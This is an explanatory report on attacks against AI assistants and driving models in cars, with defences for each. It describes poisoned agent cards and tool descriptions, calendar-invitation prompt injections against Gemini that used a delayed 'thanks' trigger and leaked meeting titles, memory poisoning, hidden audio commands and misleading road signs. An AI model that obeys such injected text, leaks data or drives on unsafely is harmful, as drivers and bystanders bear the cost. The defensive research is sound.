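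Attackers can also use the cards to manipulate a model, since the model reads the cards' descriptions when choosing an agent. Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026), in *We Have All the Cards*, probed 36.1 million internet domains and found only 310 valid public cards, of which they judged 27 suspicious and one malicious. The malicious card contained an instruction to make its agent the top recommendation for cryptocurrency tools. This resembles dishonest advertising more than theft, and a charging network could use the same trick to divert drivers from its competitors.

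### A booking that comes with a false warning

Stappen and colleagues list a false "engine failure imminent" warning among the possible attacks through A2A. The following hypothetical example extends that idea to an electric car.

A driver asks the assistant to reserve a fast charger. The assistant passes the task to the charging company's agent, which an attacker has compromised. The agent makes a real booking and returns the station, time and price. It also returns a text field with a warning that the car's battery is about to fail and that the driver should stop immediately.

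The message comes from the right agent, so it passes authentication. The model has the booking and the warning in the same context and combines them into one reply. The driver hears the warning in the voice that normally reports the car's real battery level, and may brake hard or stop somewhere dangerous.

The checks on vehicle commands, covered later, cannot block this attack because it works by distracting the driver and the assistant sends no command to the car. Stappen and colleagues cite research in which drivers took up to 27 seconds to recover full attention after using a voice system. A car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour covers 750 metres in that time.

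A booking agent does not need to report on the battery. The assistant should accept battery warnings only from the car's own systems, and should read out the booking without the extra text. The attacker could try a less dramatic message, such as a claim that the station has closed and the nearest alternative is 40 kilometres away. This is much harder to filter because charging agents ordinarily provide such information.

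### Reviewing and restricting plug-ins

#### Review and signing

A carmaker shouldn't assume that someone else has checked a tool's description. Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports to four organisations that maintain MCP software or frameworks, and the organisations rejected all five. The maintainers of LangChain, a popular framework, replied that their library should pass on tool information unchanged. Microsoft replied that its documentation already treats MCP servers as trusted.

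Automatic review catches only some attacks. A simple scanner that Shaikh and Montaruli wrote rejected 20 of their 45 scenarios and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions, mostly because these named another tool. Language models can also act as reviewers, but Guirao Aguilera and colleagues found that detection rates on artificial malicious cards ranged from 25.8% to 92.3% across nine models. A car probably needs few enough plug-ins that people can read every description as well.

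After the review, the provider or the carmaker can sign the description cryptographically. The signature shows who signed it and that nobody has altered it since, but a signed description can still be false. Lotfi and colleagues propose that an independent party also certify an agent's skills before an assistant gives it a sensitive task. This certification would not guarantee how the agent behaves at any given time.

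#### Pinned versions

The assistant's software can store a hash of each approved tool description and schema. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any character changes. If a tool's current hash doesn't match the stored one, the software disables the tool until someone reviews it again.

Pinning a plug-in's description detects a changed description, but not new code behind an unchanged description. A carmaker can partly address this by running the plug-in's code on its own servers and pinning that code too, though live information such as charger availability still has to come from outside. Pinning also delays legitimate updates, including security fixes.

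#### Fixed output formats

A strict format for a charging booking might allow only a station number, a time and a price within a set range. Software outside the model would discard everything else, including the false battery warning. MCP supports such formats but only recommends that the receiving software check results against them. Since July 2026, it has also allowed structured results to contain any value in JSON, a common data format (Model Context Protocol, 2026), so a format can be very loose, and the carmaker has to write a strict one itself.

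False values in the right format still get through, as they did in the experiments by Zhao and colleagues. Names are also hard to check, because a restaurant can call itself almost anything and a short instruction might fit in the field. The assistant could accept only an identification number and look up the name in the carmaker's map data, but this would exclude places that the map doesn't contain.

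#### Permission for one task

Plug-ins, like the assistant's own cloud access, need short-lived, narrow tokens. In the charging example, a token might allow one reservation at one station this evening for no more than €40. Lotfi and colleagues recommend signed tokens that record who made the original request and which agents have passed it on, along with credentials that only the intended recipient can use.

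Ghumare explains that under A2A's existing rules, an agent's request for authorisation grants nothing by itself, and software must not assume that a credential obtained for one step covers later messages in the same task. Credentials should also be sent outside the chain of agents, because every agent in the chain could otherwise read them.

An agent can still misuse the access its permitted task requires. The charging agent needs to know where and when the car will stop, and no token can prevent a dishonest operator from recording that.

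#### Isolation between plug-ins

The attacks that Wang and colleagues tested depend on a malicious description being in the same context as another plug-in's tools. A carmaker can prevent this by giving each plug-in a separate model session that contains only its own tools. If a weather plug-in had a malicious description, the model reading it would have no messaging tool to misuse.

Neither of the large studies measured full isolation, but Pydantic AI, one of the frameworks in the 2026 tests, has a related restriction. It does not allow two tools with the same name, which blocked the 14 scenarios where the malicious tool copied a legitimate tool's name. Overall, 16.6% of attacks on Pydantic AI succeeded, a noticeably lower rate than for most of the other frameworks.

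Drivers will often want to combine plug-ins. A request for "a charger near somewhere that has a table at seven" needs results from a charging service and a restaurant service. If one model reads both sets of results, text from either service can influence the requests it sends to the other. Developers can instead give each service its own model session and have ordinary software pass only coordinates and times between them, but then they have to predict which combinations drivers will ask for.

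## Instructions hidden in messages, calendars and memory

An attacker can get text in front of an assistant's model without a plug-in. Strangers can send a driver emails and calendar invitations, which the driver may ask the assistant to read. Researchers have used this kind of indirect prompt injection against Google's Gemini to open a window in a home. Nobody appears to have publicly shown the same attack in a car, but Google is giving in-car versions of Gemini access to much of the same data.

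### How a calendar invitation opened a window

Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, attacked three Gemini assistants that the public was already using: the web app, the mobile app and a Gemini-powered version of Google Assistant. They experimented only on their own accounts. The window attack, on the mobile app, went like this:

1. The attacker sends the victim a meeting invitation with an instruction in its title. This takes a laptop and the victim's email address.
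2. The victim asks Gemini about upcoming meetings.
3. Gemini's main model passes the request to a calendar agent, which fetches the events and returns them. The malicious title is now in the main model's context.
4. Gemini reads out the meetings as usual. The instruction tells the model to do nothing further until the victim says something like "thanks".
5. The victim says thanks. The model writes a tool call to Google Home, Google's service for controlling household devices, and the window opens.

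The delay helped the researchers get around a safeguard. Google kept each agent's context private and let only the main model start other agents, so the calendar agent couldn't call Google Home itself. But the main model could, and it received everything the calendar agent returned, including the instruction.

The attack also depends on the victim's calendar settings. Google Calendar can add invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only after the user responds to them. Nassi and colleagues expected most people to keep the default. The option for known senders gives little protection against a colleague or a former partner, who may have a strong motive to find out where the victim is.

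### The 14 scenarios

Nassi and colleagues sorted their 14 attack scenarios into five classes. They count all 14 as demonstrated, but they ran 11 and argued from related results that the other three would work.

| Class | How it works | Scenarios they ran | Scenarios they argued for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term context poisoning | Changes the assistant's replies in one conversation | Abusive speech, spam | Phishing |
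| Long-term memory poisoning | Stores an instruction for later conversations | | Disinformation |
| Tool misuse | Uses the tools of the agent that read the content | Deleting or adding calendar events | |
| Automatic agent invocation | Makes the main model call a different agent | Opening a window, switching on a boiler, switching on lights | |
| Automatic app invocation | Opens other apps on an Android phone | Downloading a file, locating the user, streaming video of the user over Zoom, stealing meeting titles, stealing email subjects | A worm that emails itself to the victim's contacts |

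The researchers stole the meeting titles by having Gemini add them to the end of a web address and open it in the phone's browser. A server logged the request, which contained the titles of six meetings. A similar attack leaked an email subject. The researchers also located the user from the phone's IP address, which usually gives only a rough area.

Most of the experiments used invitations, and a few used emails. The researchers list shared documents as a third way in but don't describe any experiment with them in detail.

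In the abusive speech scenario, Google Assistant read out insults and a false medical diagnosis. The researchers rated the harm as moderate because it was psychological, but it could be more serious for someone driving at motorway speed, for the same reason as the false battery warning in the charging example. They rated ten of the 14 scenarios as high risk or worse, using a scoring method adapted from the car industry.

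### Google's fixes and the calendar flaw of January 2026

The researchers reported the attacks to Google on 22 February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to fix them. In its statement for the paper, Google called the scenarios "theoretical", although the researchers had sent it videos of the attacks. Google said Gemini now asked for confirmation before risky actions, such as controlling a device or working across several apps. It also said it had improved its detection of suspicious links and that a classifier trained to recognise malicious instructions filtered the content.

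Google tested the fixes by rerunning the original attacks and many variations. This is a reasonable check, but it mostly measures resistance to attacks Google already knew about. Nassi and colleagues proposed a partly different set of defences. They estimated, but did not test, that defeating these would take expertise in AI, a cluster of specialised processors, inside knowledge of the safeguards and several months.

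In January 2026, the security company Miggo published a new calendar attack on Gemini. The attacker again sent an invitation, this time with the instruction in the event's description. SiliconANGLE's *Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data* (2026) described it as a carefully worded prompt in natural language.

When the user asked about their schedule, Gemini replied that the time slot was free. It also created a new event and wrote a summary of the user's private meetings in its description, according to Miggo, quoted in Security Boulevard's *Exploiting Google Gemini to Abuse Calendar Invites Illustrates AI Threats* (2026). In many company calendars, the attacker could read the summary in the event. Google confirmed the flaw and had fixed it by the time the news came out.

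SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini* described the attack as needing no user interaction, although the user did have to ask Gemini a question. The user never had to click on anything or approve the new event, so Google's confirmations either did not cover creating an event or failed to appear. The link filter did not help because the stolen data left through the calendar.

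The flaw shows that an attacker could get past Google's deployed defences with ordinary language a few months after Google had strengthened them. It is only one case, which is too little to establish a success rate, and Google may have closed many other routes. But the estimate that an attack would need specialised processors and several months now looks too optimistic, at least for the defences Google used.

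### What Gemini can read in a car

Google offers Gemini in cars with Google built-in and through Android Auto, which runs on the driver's phone and uses the car's screen. Android Auto gained access to personal data before cars with Google built-in did.

| Data | Android Auto | Cars with Google built-in |
|---|---|---|
| Text messages | Summaries and replies | Summaries and replies |
| Gmail | Searches and summaries | Promised in April 2026 for the "near future" |
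| Calendar | Google and Samsung calendars | Promised in April 2026 |
| Tasks and notes | Google and Samsung apps | Not in the April announcement |
| Google Home | Not in the 2025 announcement | Promised in April 2026 |
| Personal Intelligence, which combines data from Gmail, Calendar, Photos, Maps and other Google services | Announced in October 2026 | Due in the months after October 2026 |

The Android Auto entries come mainly from Kim's *Gemini is here for Android Auto* (2025), and those for cars with Google built-in from Agnihotri. Leong's *Google Puts Gemini AI In The Passenger Seat To Co-Pilot Android Auto* (2026) lists the sources for Personal Intelligence, and Bonifacic reported the timing. In cars with Google built-in, Gemini could therefore read text messages from the start of the rollout, but Google said access to email and calendars would come later.

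The new features often act on text that someone else wrote. In Leong's example, a driver says "Take me to my doctor's appointment", and Gemini finds the address in a calendar invitation and starts navigation. In Kim's, the driver asks Gemini to find a hotel's address in an email and navigate there.

An attacker could exploit either feature without a prompt injection. A fake invitation titled "Doctor's appointment" could contain the wrong address. A classifier for malicious instructions would find none, and the model would be doing what the driver asked. Gemini could reduce the risk by reading out the address and the sender's name before it starts navigation, and by preferring events that the driver created or accepted.

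Strangers' text can reach the model even if the driver hasn't given it access to an inbox. In Android Auto, Gemini uses reviews to answer questions about businesses, and anyone can write a review. Nassi and colleagues warned that attackers could put instructions in the names of fake restaurant listings on Google Maps, which might affect anyone who asks for somewhere to eat nearby. They called these listings "digital mines" but did not test one.

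They also warned about assistants that process messages as soon as they arrive, because an attack would not depend on the user asking a question. Google's Magic Cue feature appears to work this way. Kim explained in May 2026 that if a friend texts to ask for an address, Magic Cue finds it in the driver's messages, email or calendar and offers to send it with a single tap. Google planned to bring the feature to Android Auto later that year, on supported phones. The driver can stop a bad reply by not tapping, but one tap is also enough to send private information to someone posing as a friend.

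### Would the attack work in a car?

No public demonstration of the attack in a car had turned up by early December 2026. This is fairly weak evidence of safety, because the features are new and companies may not publish what their own testers find. The experiments on Gemini's web and mobile apps give some idea of what would carry over to cars.

These attacks may be harder to carry out against a car's assistant today. The experiments date from early 2025, when the assistants used models such as Gemini 2.0 Flash, and Google has since replaced the models and added defences. An assistant on the head unit may also have fewer tools than one on a phone, and might, for instance, be unable to open arbitrary web addresses.

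Other differences favour the attacker. A driver who hears a spoken summary of three new messages does not see the strange wording in one of them. A phone user might notice an invitation with a long, odd title, but a driver watching the road is less likely to. People also tend to say "thanks" to a voice assistant, and the attack on the window used that word as its trigger.

The assistant's tools determine what an attacker is likely to target, as in these hypothetical examples. Gemini can already add the driver's estimated arrival time to a text message, so an injected instruction could try to send that time to the attacker, who could then estimate where the driver is. It could also try to change the destination. Once Google Home is available in the car, an attacker could try to open the garage while the owner is an hour away, if the garage door is connected and Google allows the command.

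Rivian's assistant would be an obvious one to test because it already has access to a Google calendar and the front trunk. Rivian has not described in detail the checks that determine whether a calendar invitation could affect the trunk.

### Instructions that stay in memory

Many assistants store facts and preferences between conversations. Gemini uses its store, which includes a feature called "Saved Info", to personalise later replies. In memory poisoning, an attacker plants an instruction in the store.

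Memory poisoning begins with an ordinary prompt injection, for example in an email. The injected text tells the model to save an instruction to its memory, where it will affect the next conversation even if the victim deletes the email. Nassi and colleagues give the example of an instruction to always recommend investing in a certain Kickstarter project. They did not run this attack because the security researcher Johann Rehberger had already demonstrated memory poisoning on Gemini's web app. They note that Rehberger also used the technique on ChatGPT to set up a channel for sending it further commands.

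Poisoned memory is difficult to trace. A driver who gets odd advice about charging stations in March has little reason to connect it to an email from January. The stored text may also look like one of the driver's own preferences, so the model might be more likely to follow it than the same words in a stranger's message.

Cars make this worse because several people may use one car, and one person may use several cars. The effect depends on where the assistant keeps its memory:

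- **With the driver's account:** The memory follows the driver. Somebody could pick up a poisoned entry while reading email on a laptop and carry it into a rental car the next week.
- **With the car:** The memory affects whoever drives next. A renter would not even need a prompt injection, because they could simply tell the assistant to remember something false.
- **With the car's profile in the carmaker's cloud:** The memory may survive a factory reset of the head unit. If the reset deletes only the local copy, the buyer of a used car could inherit the seller's entries.

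A family car that stays signed in to one account has a similar problem, because a passenger can add to the memory stored in the owner's account just by speaking. These scenarios are inferences from how stored memory works, and nobody seems to have published tests of them in cars.

The most direct defence, proposed by Nassi and colleagues, is that the assistant should not update its long-term memory after a tool has brought in outside data. The rule needs to cover the rest of the conversation, because a hidden instruction could otherwise tell the assistant to wait until the driver next says "thanks" and update its memory then. This would sometimes annoy drivers, since one who says "remember the gate code Jane sent" would have to enter the code by hand or confirm it on the screen while parked.

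Carmakers can also limit what the memory contains. A cabin temperature or a home address can go in a fixed field, which ordinary software can check and which leaves little room for an instruction. For entries that need free text, the software can record the date and source so that the owner can find and delete suspicious ones. Rental cars should delete the memory when a customer returns the car, so that each hire starts with an empty one. A factory reset before a sale should also delete the copy in the cloud.

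### Defences aimed at the content

The defences below try to detect a hidden instruction or stop the model from following it. A later section covers how carmakers can design the system to limit the damage when the model follows one anyway.

#### Classifiers

A classifier checks an email or invitation before the main model reads it, and the software removes the text if it looks malicious. The software can also use simpler rules. Nassi and colleagues suggest looking for the @ sign, which users type to call one of Gemini's agents. Simple rules are predictable and need little computing power, but they catch only the patterns someone thought to include.

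A persistent attacker can get past even a very good classifier. Suppose the classifier catches 99% of malicious invitations, and each miss is independent of the others. An attacker who sends 100 different versions then has a 63% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.99^100). In practice the misses aren't independent, which may help the attacker more, because anyone can open a Gemini account, try different wordings until one works, and send only that one.

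A stricter classifier also removes more harmless messages. If it removes one harmless message in 1,000, a driver who gets 50 messages a day will lose one about every three weeks. The assistant should therefore tell the driver when it has withheld a message, so that the driver can read it later.

#### Link sanitising

Software can remove suspicious web addresses from the model's output, or refuse to open them. This defends against the method that Nassi and colleagues used to steal meeting titles. A carmaker can be stricter than Google can on a phone, because a driver rarely needs the assistant to open a web page. The head unit could allow only a short list of addresses, or none.

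But Miggo's attack needed no link. An assistant in a car could leak data through any tool that sends something to another person, such as a text message, a calendar event or a booking request. The carmaker needs to check every such tool for this kind of leak.

#### Marking untrusted text

Attackers can imitate the markers that developers put around outside content. Nassi and colleagues wrote invitation titles with fake markers that made it look as if the list of events had ended and new instructions followed.

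Ordinary software can remove anything in an email that resembles a marker. It can also generate a new random marker for each conversation that an outsider can't predict. These measures stop attackers from faking markers, but the model may still follow an instruction that is correctly marked as part of an email.

#### Training the model

Developers also train models to treat instructions in external content as information rather than commands. Google uses a related measure called "security thought reinforcement", which adds text to the model's context reminding it to stick to the user's request.

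Low attack success rates against the newest Claude models in Shaikh and Montaruli's tests suggest that training probably helps. But those tests used tool descriptions rather than emails, and they can't show how well a particular car's assistant would resist an attacker who keeps changing the wording.

#### Comparing two runs

Nassi and colleagues propose running a request twice, with and without the outside content. If the results differ, the assistant asks the user before acting. When a driver asks about today's meetings, neither run should open the garage, so a garage command in only one of them is a strong warning sign.

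The method works less well when the driver wants the assistant to use the content. "Take me to my doctor's appointment" will always give different results with and without the calendar, so the assistant would ask the driver every time. The comparison also has to continue after the first answer, because the malicious tool call may not come until the driver says thanks. Each comparison takes extra computation and may cause a delay.

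#### Confirmation

Asking the user to confirm an action can stop an attack that has already misled the model, as long as the question describes the action accurately. Ordinary software should write the question from the actual tool call, for example "Send your arrival time to [phone number]?" If the model writes the question, an attacker who controls the model can make the action sound harmless.

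A spoken answer is a weaker form of confirmation than a tap. In the home experiments, both "thanks" and "sure" worked as triggers, and a driver may say "sure" to a passenger. Google requires a tap for two of the Android Auto features Kim announced, food orders and Magic Cue replies. But a tap briefly takes the driver's attention off the road, so the assistant could hold less urgent requests until the car stops.

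Drivers will also stop paying attention if the assistant asks them to confirm actions too often. It makes sense to ask only about actions that reveal data, open something or change the destination on the basis of outside text, and not about changing the volume.

Nassi and colleagues also suggest a countdown with a cancel button, but only as a last resort. A countdown suits cars poorly because the action goes ahead if a busy driver does nothing. The researchers also recommend that assistants report completed actions and offer to reverse them. This would work for an open garage door if the driver notices in time, but the assistant can't take back a location it has already sent.

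## False input through microphones, cameras and sensors

An attacker can also reach the models in a car without sending the driver a message. A loudspeaker near the car can play a command into the assistant's microphone, and a printed sign can put words into a driving model's camera image. Researchers have misled models in both ways, but mostly in experiments on computers, phones and small robots rather than in cars.

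### False voice commands

A false voice command can come from three sources:

- **Another person.** A passenger, or somebody at an open window, gives an ordinary spoken command.
- **A recording.** A loudspeaker plays the owner's voice, which an attacker has recorded earlier or imitated with software.
- **Altered audio.** Music, speech or noise contains a command that the model picks up but people nearby do not notice.

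Attacks using hidden voice commands are older than language-model assistants. One, called DolphinAttack, shifted speech up to ultrasonic frequencies, which people cannot hear. Slight distortion in the microphone recreates the speech at normal frequencies, so the speech recogniser receives an ordinary command. *Robust Sensor Fusion Algorithms Against Voice Command Attacks in Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) lists Audi vehicles among the targets. *Towards Robust and Secure Embodied AI* (2025), a survey, cites a demonstration in which inaudible commands operated several features inside an Audi.

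*Light Commands* (2020) used lasers to send commands to voice assistants, because a microphone responds to a flickering beam as if it were sound. The researchers also examined what an attacker could do to a car through a hijacked assistant linked to the owner's account. They could unlock a Tesla Model S, and unlock and start a Ford. But the Tesla would not start without its key nearby, and the Ford's engine stopped as soon as they shifted out of park. These safeguards did not depend on the microphone, so they worked no matter how the command arrived.

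### Models that process sound directly

Attackers can fool a separate speech recogniser, but the false command then appears in the transcript, where software or the driver may notice it.

Newer audio models process sound without first transcribing it, because transcription takes time and loses information about the sound, as Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*. Some of these models convert sound into audio tokens, which they process alongside text tokens. Others convert it into lists of numbers in the format the model uses internally for text, and some do both.

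Attacks on an audio model can be harder to detect because an attacker can look for changes to the sound that push the model towards a particular output without adding words that anyone could transcribe. As a check, a carmaker could run a separate speech recogniser alongside the audio model. If the transcript contains only a question about the weather but the model writes a tool call to send an email, the software could refuse the call. This suggested check is untested and would miss attacks that fool both systems.

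### Commands hidden in audio files

Chen and colleagues published the most thorough study of these attacks in April 2026. They assumed that the attacker has altered a recording without knowing what a user will ask an assistant to do with it, such as transcribe a meeting or identify a song.

The attack software started with a harmless audio clip and a reply the attacker wanted, such as a tool call. It repeatedly adjusted the clip to make that reply more likely across many user requests, with a penalty for audible differences. It also shaped the changes to resemble the echo of a room. In most tests, the clip was 15 seconds long.

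This process requires access to the model's internal parameters. The researchers had that access for all 13 models in the main tests because anyone can download them. They designed each clip using 100 user requests and tested it on 100 others. Across six kinds of misbehaviour, average success rates ranged from 79% to 96%. The attack worked least well against SpeechGPT, an older model with only 1,000 audio tokens, which left the attacker fewer options.

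Three of the models could use tools, which makes them the most relevant to cars. The altered clips got them to run web searches, download files, and read calendar entries and email them to the attacker. The calendar theft worked only 59% of the time on Mistral's Voxtral-Mini because the model often asked the user for confirmation before sending the email.

The researchers then took clips that had worked on related models on their own computers and sent them to three commercial models through their APIs, without access to those models' parameters. The clips triggered tool misuse 58% of the time on a Microsoft model, and 65% and 41% of the time on two Mistral models. Keeping a model's parameters secret therefore gives limited protection if a closely related model is public.

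The researchers passed audio files directly to the models instead of playing them aloud to a microphone, and they left tests on real devices to future work. The closest equivalent in a car would be a voice message or other recording that the assistant receives as a file.

The defences the researchers tested gave mixed results. Adding examples of attacks to the model's instructions lowered most success rates by less than seven percentage points. Asking the model to check its own reply against the user's request caught 28% of attacks. A detector that measured how strongly the model focused on the recording, compared with the user's request, caught 93%, but this fell to 69% when the attacker made the recordings slightly weaker to avoid detection. The detector also needs access to the model's internals, so a carmaker that rents a model would have to rely on the provider to run it.

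### Attacks through the air

A loudspeaker, the air and a microphone all change a sound, which can stop a carefully altered clip from working as an attack. Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* by playing audio through a laptop speaker, recording it on an iPhone and giving the recording to Qwen2-Audio, a model whose parameters they had.

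Audio clips designed without allowing for background noise, missing frequencies and shifts in timing never worked. When the researchers simulated these changes while designing the clip, it succeeded in all ten runs of the model, though success meant only that the model wrote the intended words.

Telling the model to ignore background noise made no difference, but changing the recording's sample rate stopped the attack completely, as did compressing the recording with EnCodec, a neural audio codec. A car that compresses speech before sending it to the cloud might therefore get some protection by accident, though its codec may behave differently from EnCodec. The researchers warn that an attacker who knows about such a defence could design the clip to survive it.

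In *Piggybacking on Perception*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) assumed that the attacker cannot access the model's internals and plays the sound while the user is already talking to the assistant, so the attacker does not need to trigger the wake phrase. Across ten methods, the attacks succeeded 69.1% of the time on average against a preview version of Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The model ran in a test environment that recorded its tool calls, so the result does not show that a finished product would have carried them out. The researchers also tried selected attacks on a commercial phone, the Doubao AI Smartphone, with human volunteers.

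Many of these sounds were audible but hard to understand, such as whispers, fast speech or noise. The researchers suggest that the noise-like ones would suit a car, where people are less likely to notice a brief odd sound.

### What changes inside a car

Road noise can drown out small alterations to audio, but it can also hide the attack from the driver. An attacker would probably do better with a parked car, which is quieter. A command to open something is also most useful to a thief when the car is parked.

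**The car's own loudspeakers** could play an altered podcast or song. *Sirens' Whisper* (2026) considers such attacks, in which ordinary speakers emit near-ultrasonic sound, possibly within media the victim chose to play. The car has the exact audio it is playing, so it can defend against this by subtracting that audio from the microphone signal. Many voice systems already do this to pick up speech over music, but it does not remove sound from a passenger's phone.

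Software can estimate where a sound came from by comparing when it reaches different microphones. If two microphones are 20 centimetres apart, a sound from one side reaches the nearer one up to 0.6 milliseconds earlier. The assistant could use such differences to accept certain commands only from the driver's seat. Reflections from the windows make the estimate less reliable, and a phone playing a command near the driver's head would still appear to be in the right place. Microphone arrays may also help distinguish a live voice from a recording. *Your Microphone Array Retains Your Identity* (2025) proposes this for smart speakers, but a car cabin has different acoustics.

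### Checking who is speaking

Speaker verification compares a voice with a stored sample. *CBW* (2025) describes the usual method. The owner first records several sentences, and a model converts each into a list of numbers that represents the voice. The average of these lists, *v*, is the owner's voiceprint. When someone gives a command *x*, the system converts it in the same way into *f(x)* and accepts the speaker if

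sim(*f(x)*, *v*) > *T*

where sim measures similarity and *T* is a threshold. A higher threshold keeps out more strangers but also rejects the owner more often, for example when they have a cold or the window is open.

Speaker verification works best against another person speaking normally. A good recording of the owner can pass, so the system needs a separate test for whether the voice is live. *AuthGlass* (2025), which concerns smart glasses, treats speaker verification and liveness detection as different problems for the same reason. Altered audio can get around both tests. If it plays while the owner is talking, the owner's real voice may be enough to pass them, and if it reaches the model as a file, neither test is applied.

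Liu and colleagues point out that registering voices is impractical for devices with many temporary users, which would include rental cars. Their defence, which needs no registration, separates overlapping sounds and checks whether they all come from the same speaker. It detected attacks with up to 96% accuracy but gave more false alarms when several people were talking, which could make it annoying in a family car.

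These errors also affect later safeguards. *From Intent to Action* (2026), which tests how language models decide whether to carry out spoken vehicle commands, assumes that the car has correctly identified the speaker's role and flagged suspected recordings. A real car will sometimes misidentify speakers or recordings, so it also needs limits on what an unverified speaker can do (covered in a later section).

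### Misleading signs on the road

Some driving models can read text in camera images, so they can also treat a stranger's sign as an instruction. Earlier attacks on automated driving included false lidar signals (lidar measures distance with lasers) and patterns on the road that confused lane detection. A written instruction instead exploits the model's ability to process language.

Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, designed signs to mislead such models. The team, from UC Santa Cruz and Johns Hopkins University, presented the work at the 2026 IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning. They tested two general-purpose models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller open model InternVL2.5 8B, on four tasks:

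- **Driving.** A research system called DriveLM asked the model questions about photographs from a real car and then had it choose an action, such as braking. The researchers added the signs to the photographs digitally.
- **Landing a drone.** The model chose between a safe and an unsafe rooftop in a simulator.
- **Finding a police car.** The model searched simulated drone images for a particular patrol car.
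- **Driving a small robot car.** The researchers put printed signs in a university building, with another robot blocking the way.

The table shows how often each model gave the answer the attacker wanted. The first three rows use images that the researchers had not used to design the signs.

| Test | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
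| Driving photographs | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Drone landing | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Police car search | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Robot car, sign on the other robot | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Robot car, sign at the side | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

The sign's effect on InternVL is smaller than it first appears, because the model gave the dangerous answer in a third of the driving tests even without the sign. GPT-4o made few such mistakes until the sign was added. Burbano and colleagues think GPT-4o was more vulnerable because it reads text better. If so, newer models will not necessarily be safer, since they tend to read text even better.

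The researchers also tested a complete simulated drone flight. The drone always chose the safe roof when there was no sign, but it went to the unsafe roof in 92% of runs when there was one.

UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* gives attack success rates of 81.8% for driverless cars, 95.5% for tracking objects from a drone and 68.1% for drone landing. The underlying paper reports the same driving figure for GPT-4o on the photographs used to design the signs, but its landing figure on such images is 72.8%.

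In one robot test, GPT-4o's explanation identified the obstacle and the risk of a collision, but the model still ordered the robot to proceed because the sign suggested that this was safe. In a driving test, it chose to turn left while pedestrians were crossing, and its explanation treated the sign as part of the traffic signals.

The wording of the signs mattered more than their design. Signs meant to make GPT-4o drive on worked 66.2% of the time with well-chosen words in plain colours, and 84.2% of the time when the researchers also optimised the colours. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mix of Spanish and English also worked in examples.

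The attacker in this study had the advantage of knowing the model's standing instructions and being able to test signs on it in advance. This is realistic for a public model such as GPT-4o but harder for a carmaker's private one, although an attacker could buy the car and experiment with it.

#### Proposed defences

Burbano and colleagues suggested three kinds of defence but did not test them. Software could look for suspicious text in the image or in the model's output. Developers could train the model to resist signs that carry such text. They could also adapt methods that guarantee correct results when an attacker controls only a small part of an image.

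A driving model cannot ignore all text, because road signs and people directing traffic at roadworks give it legitimate instructions. Authenticating those instructions is also difficult on a public road, where the car has no list of everyone who may direct traffic. The researchers nevertheless plan to explore ways to authenticate written instructions, according to UC Santa Cruz. Their paper puts more emphasis on having the system judge whether an instruction is appropriate in the current situation. A sign that tells the car to proceed should carry little weight when a pedestrian is in front of the car.

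### Small changes to measurements

Some research systems describe traffic to a language model in text, including the positions and speeds of nearby cars. Wang and Liu changed one of these values in *Robustness of LLM-enabled vehicle trajectory prediction under data security threats* (November 2025). They used Meta's 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, further trained on recordings of German motorway traffic. The model predicted where a vehicle would be over the next four seconds and whether it would change lanes.

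The attack software could change one measurement of one nearby vehicle by up to 10%. It tried different changes and kept those that made the prediction worse.

| | No attack | Random change | Chosen change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average position error after four seconds | 0.70 m | 0.66 m | 0.90 m |
| Lane-change score (F1, out of 100) | 92 | 91 | 81 |

The F1 score reflects both missed lane changes and false predictions of them. An extra 20 centimetres of position error is small compared with the width of a lane, so the lower lane-change score is more worrying. The car might brake for a falsely predicted lane change or fail to prepare for a real one. Random changes did no clear harm, which suggests that ordinary sensor noise would not cause the same problem.

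This was close to a worst case. The software chose changes by measuring how far the predictions were from what happened next, which an attacker on the road would not know. The attacker would also have to get the false value into the car by deceiving a sensor or sending false data over a wireless link.

A version of the model trained to explain its reasoning first was somewhat more robust. Its lane-change score fell from 95 to 88, and its position error rose from 0.69 to 0.77 metres. Generating the explanations takes more computation, which is a disadvantage when the car has to react quickly.

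### Instructions injected into a driving model

In *RoboDriveVLM*, Liao, Qi and colleagues (2025) tested models that plan a car's path from camera images and a text prompt. They added malicious text to the prompt and counted how often the models failed to produce a valid path. The tests used recorded driving scenes, with 5,689 frames for each type of interference.

| System | Invalid outputs under attack |
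|---|---|
| DriveVLM | 673 |
| OpenEMMA | 2,490 |
| RoboDriveVLM, cameras only | 2,784 |
| RoboDriveVLM, with lidar and radar | 2,916 |
| RoboDriveVLM, with lidar, radar and adaptation | 32 |

In the worst case, the model produced no usable path for about half the frames. The average path error barely changed, but only because the calculation excluded invalid outputs. Simulated conversation in the car had a similar effect on OpenEMMA, with 2,919 invalid outputs. Carmakers should therefore be careful about passing cabin conversation to a driving model, even when there is no attack.

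Adding lidar and radar did not help by itself, because the malicious text still reached the same model. The adaptation method helped, and it worked in two steps. The model produced separate paths from lidar, the cameras and all the sensors together, then adjusted its parameters towards the path it gave the highest probability.

The researchers used 32 test samples for this adjustment, so the model may perform worse against an attack that differs from those samples. An attack can also make a model assign high probability to a wrong path.

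### How close the tests are to real driving software

None of the driving systems in these studies is production software. The DriveLM test used photographs from a real car, but its general-purpose models had no driving-specific training. The robot car was physical, but it was small and drove indoors. Wang and Liu's model was trained for driving, but it predicted recorded traffic and did not control a vehicle.

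RoboDriveVLM comes closest to a production system in its inputs and outputs, since it turns camera, lidar and radar data into a path. But it is a research model tested on recordings. Liao and colleagues also rebuilt DriveVLM and OpenEMMA from published descriptions, because most commercial systems of this kind are closed.

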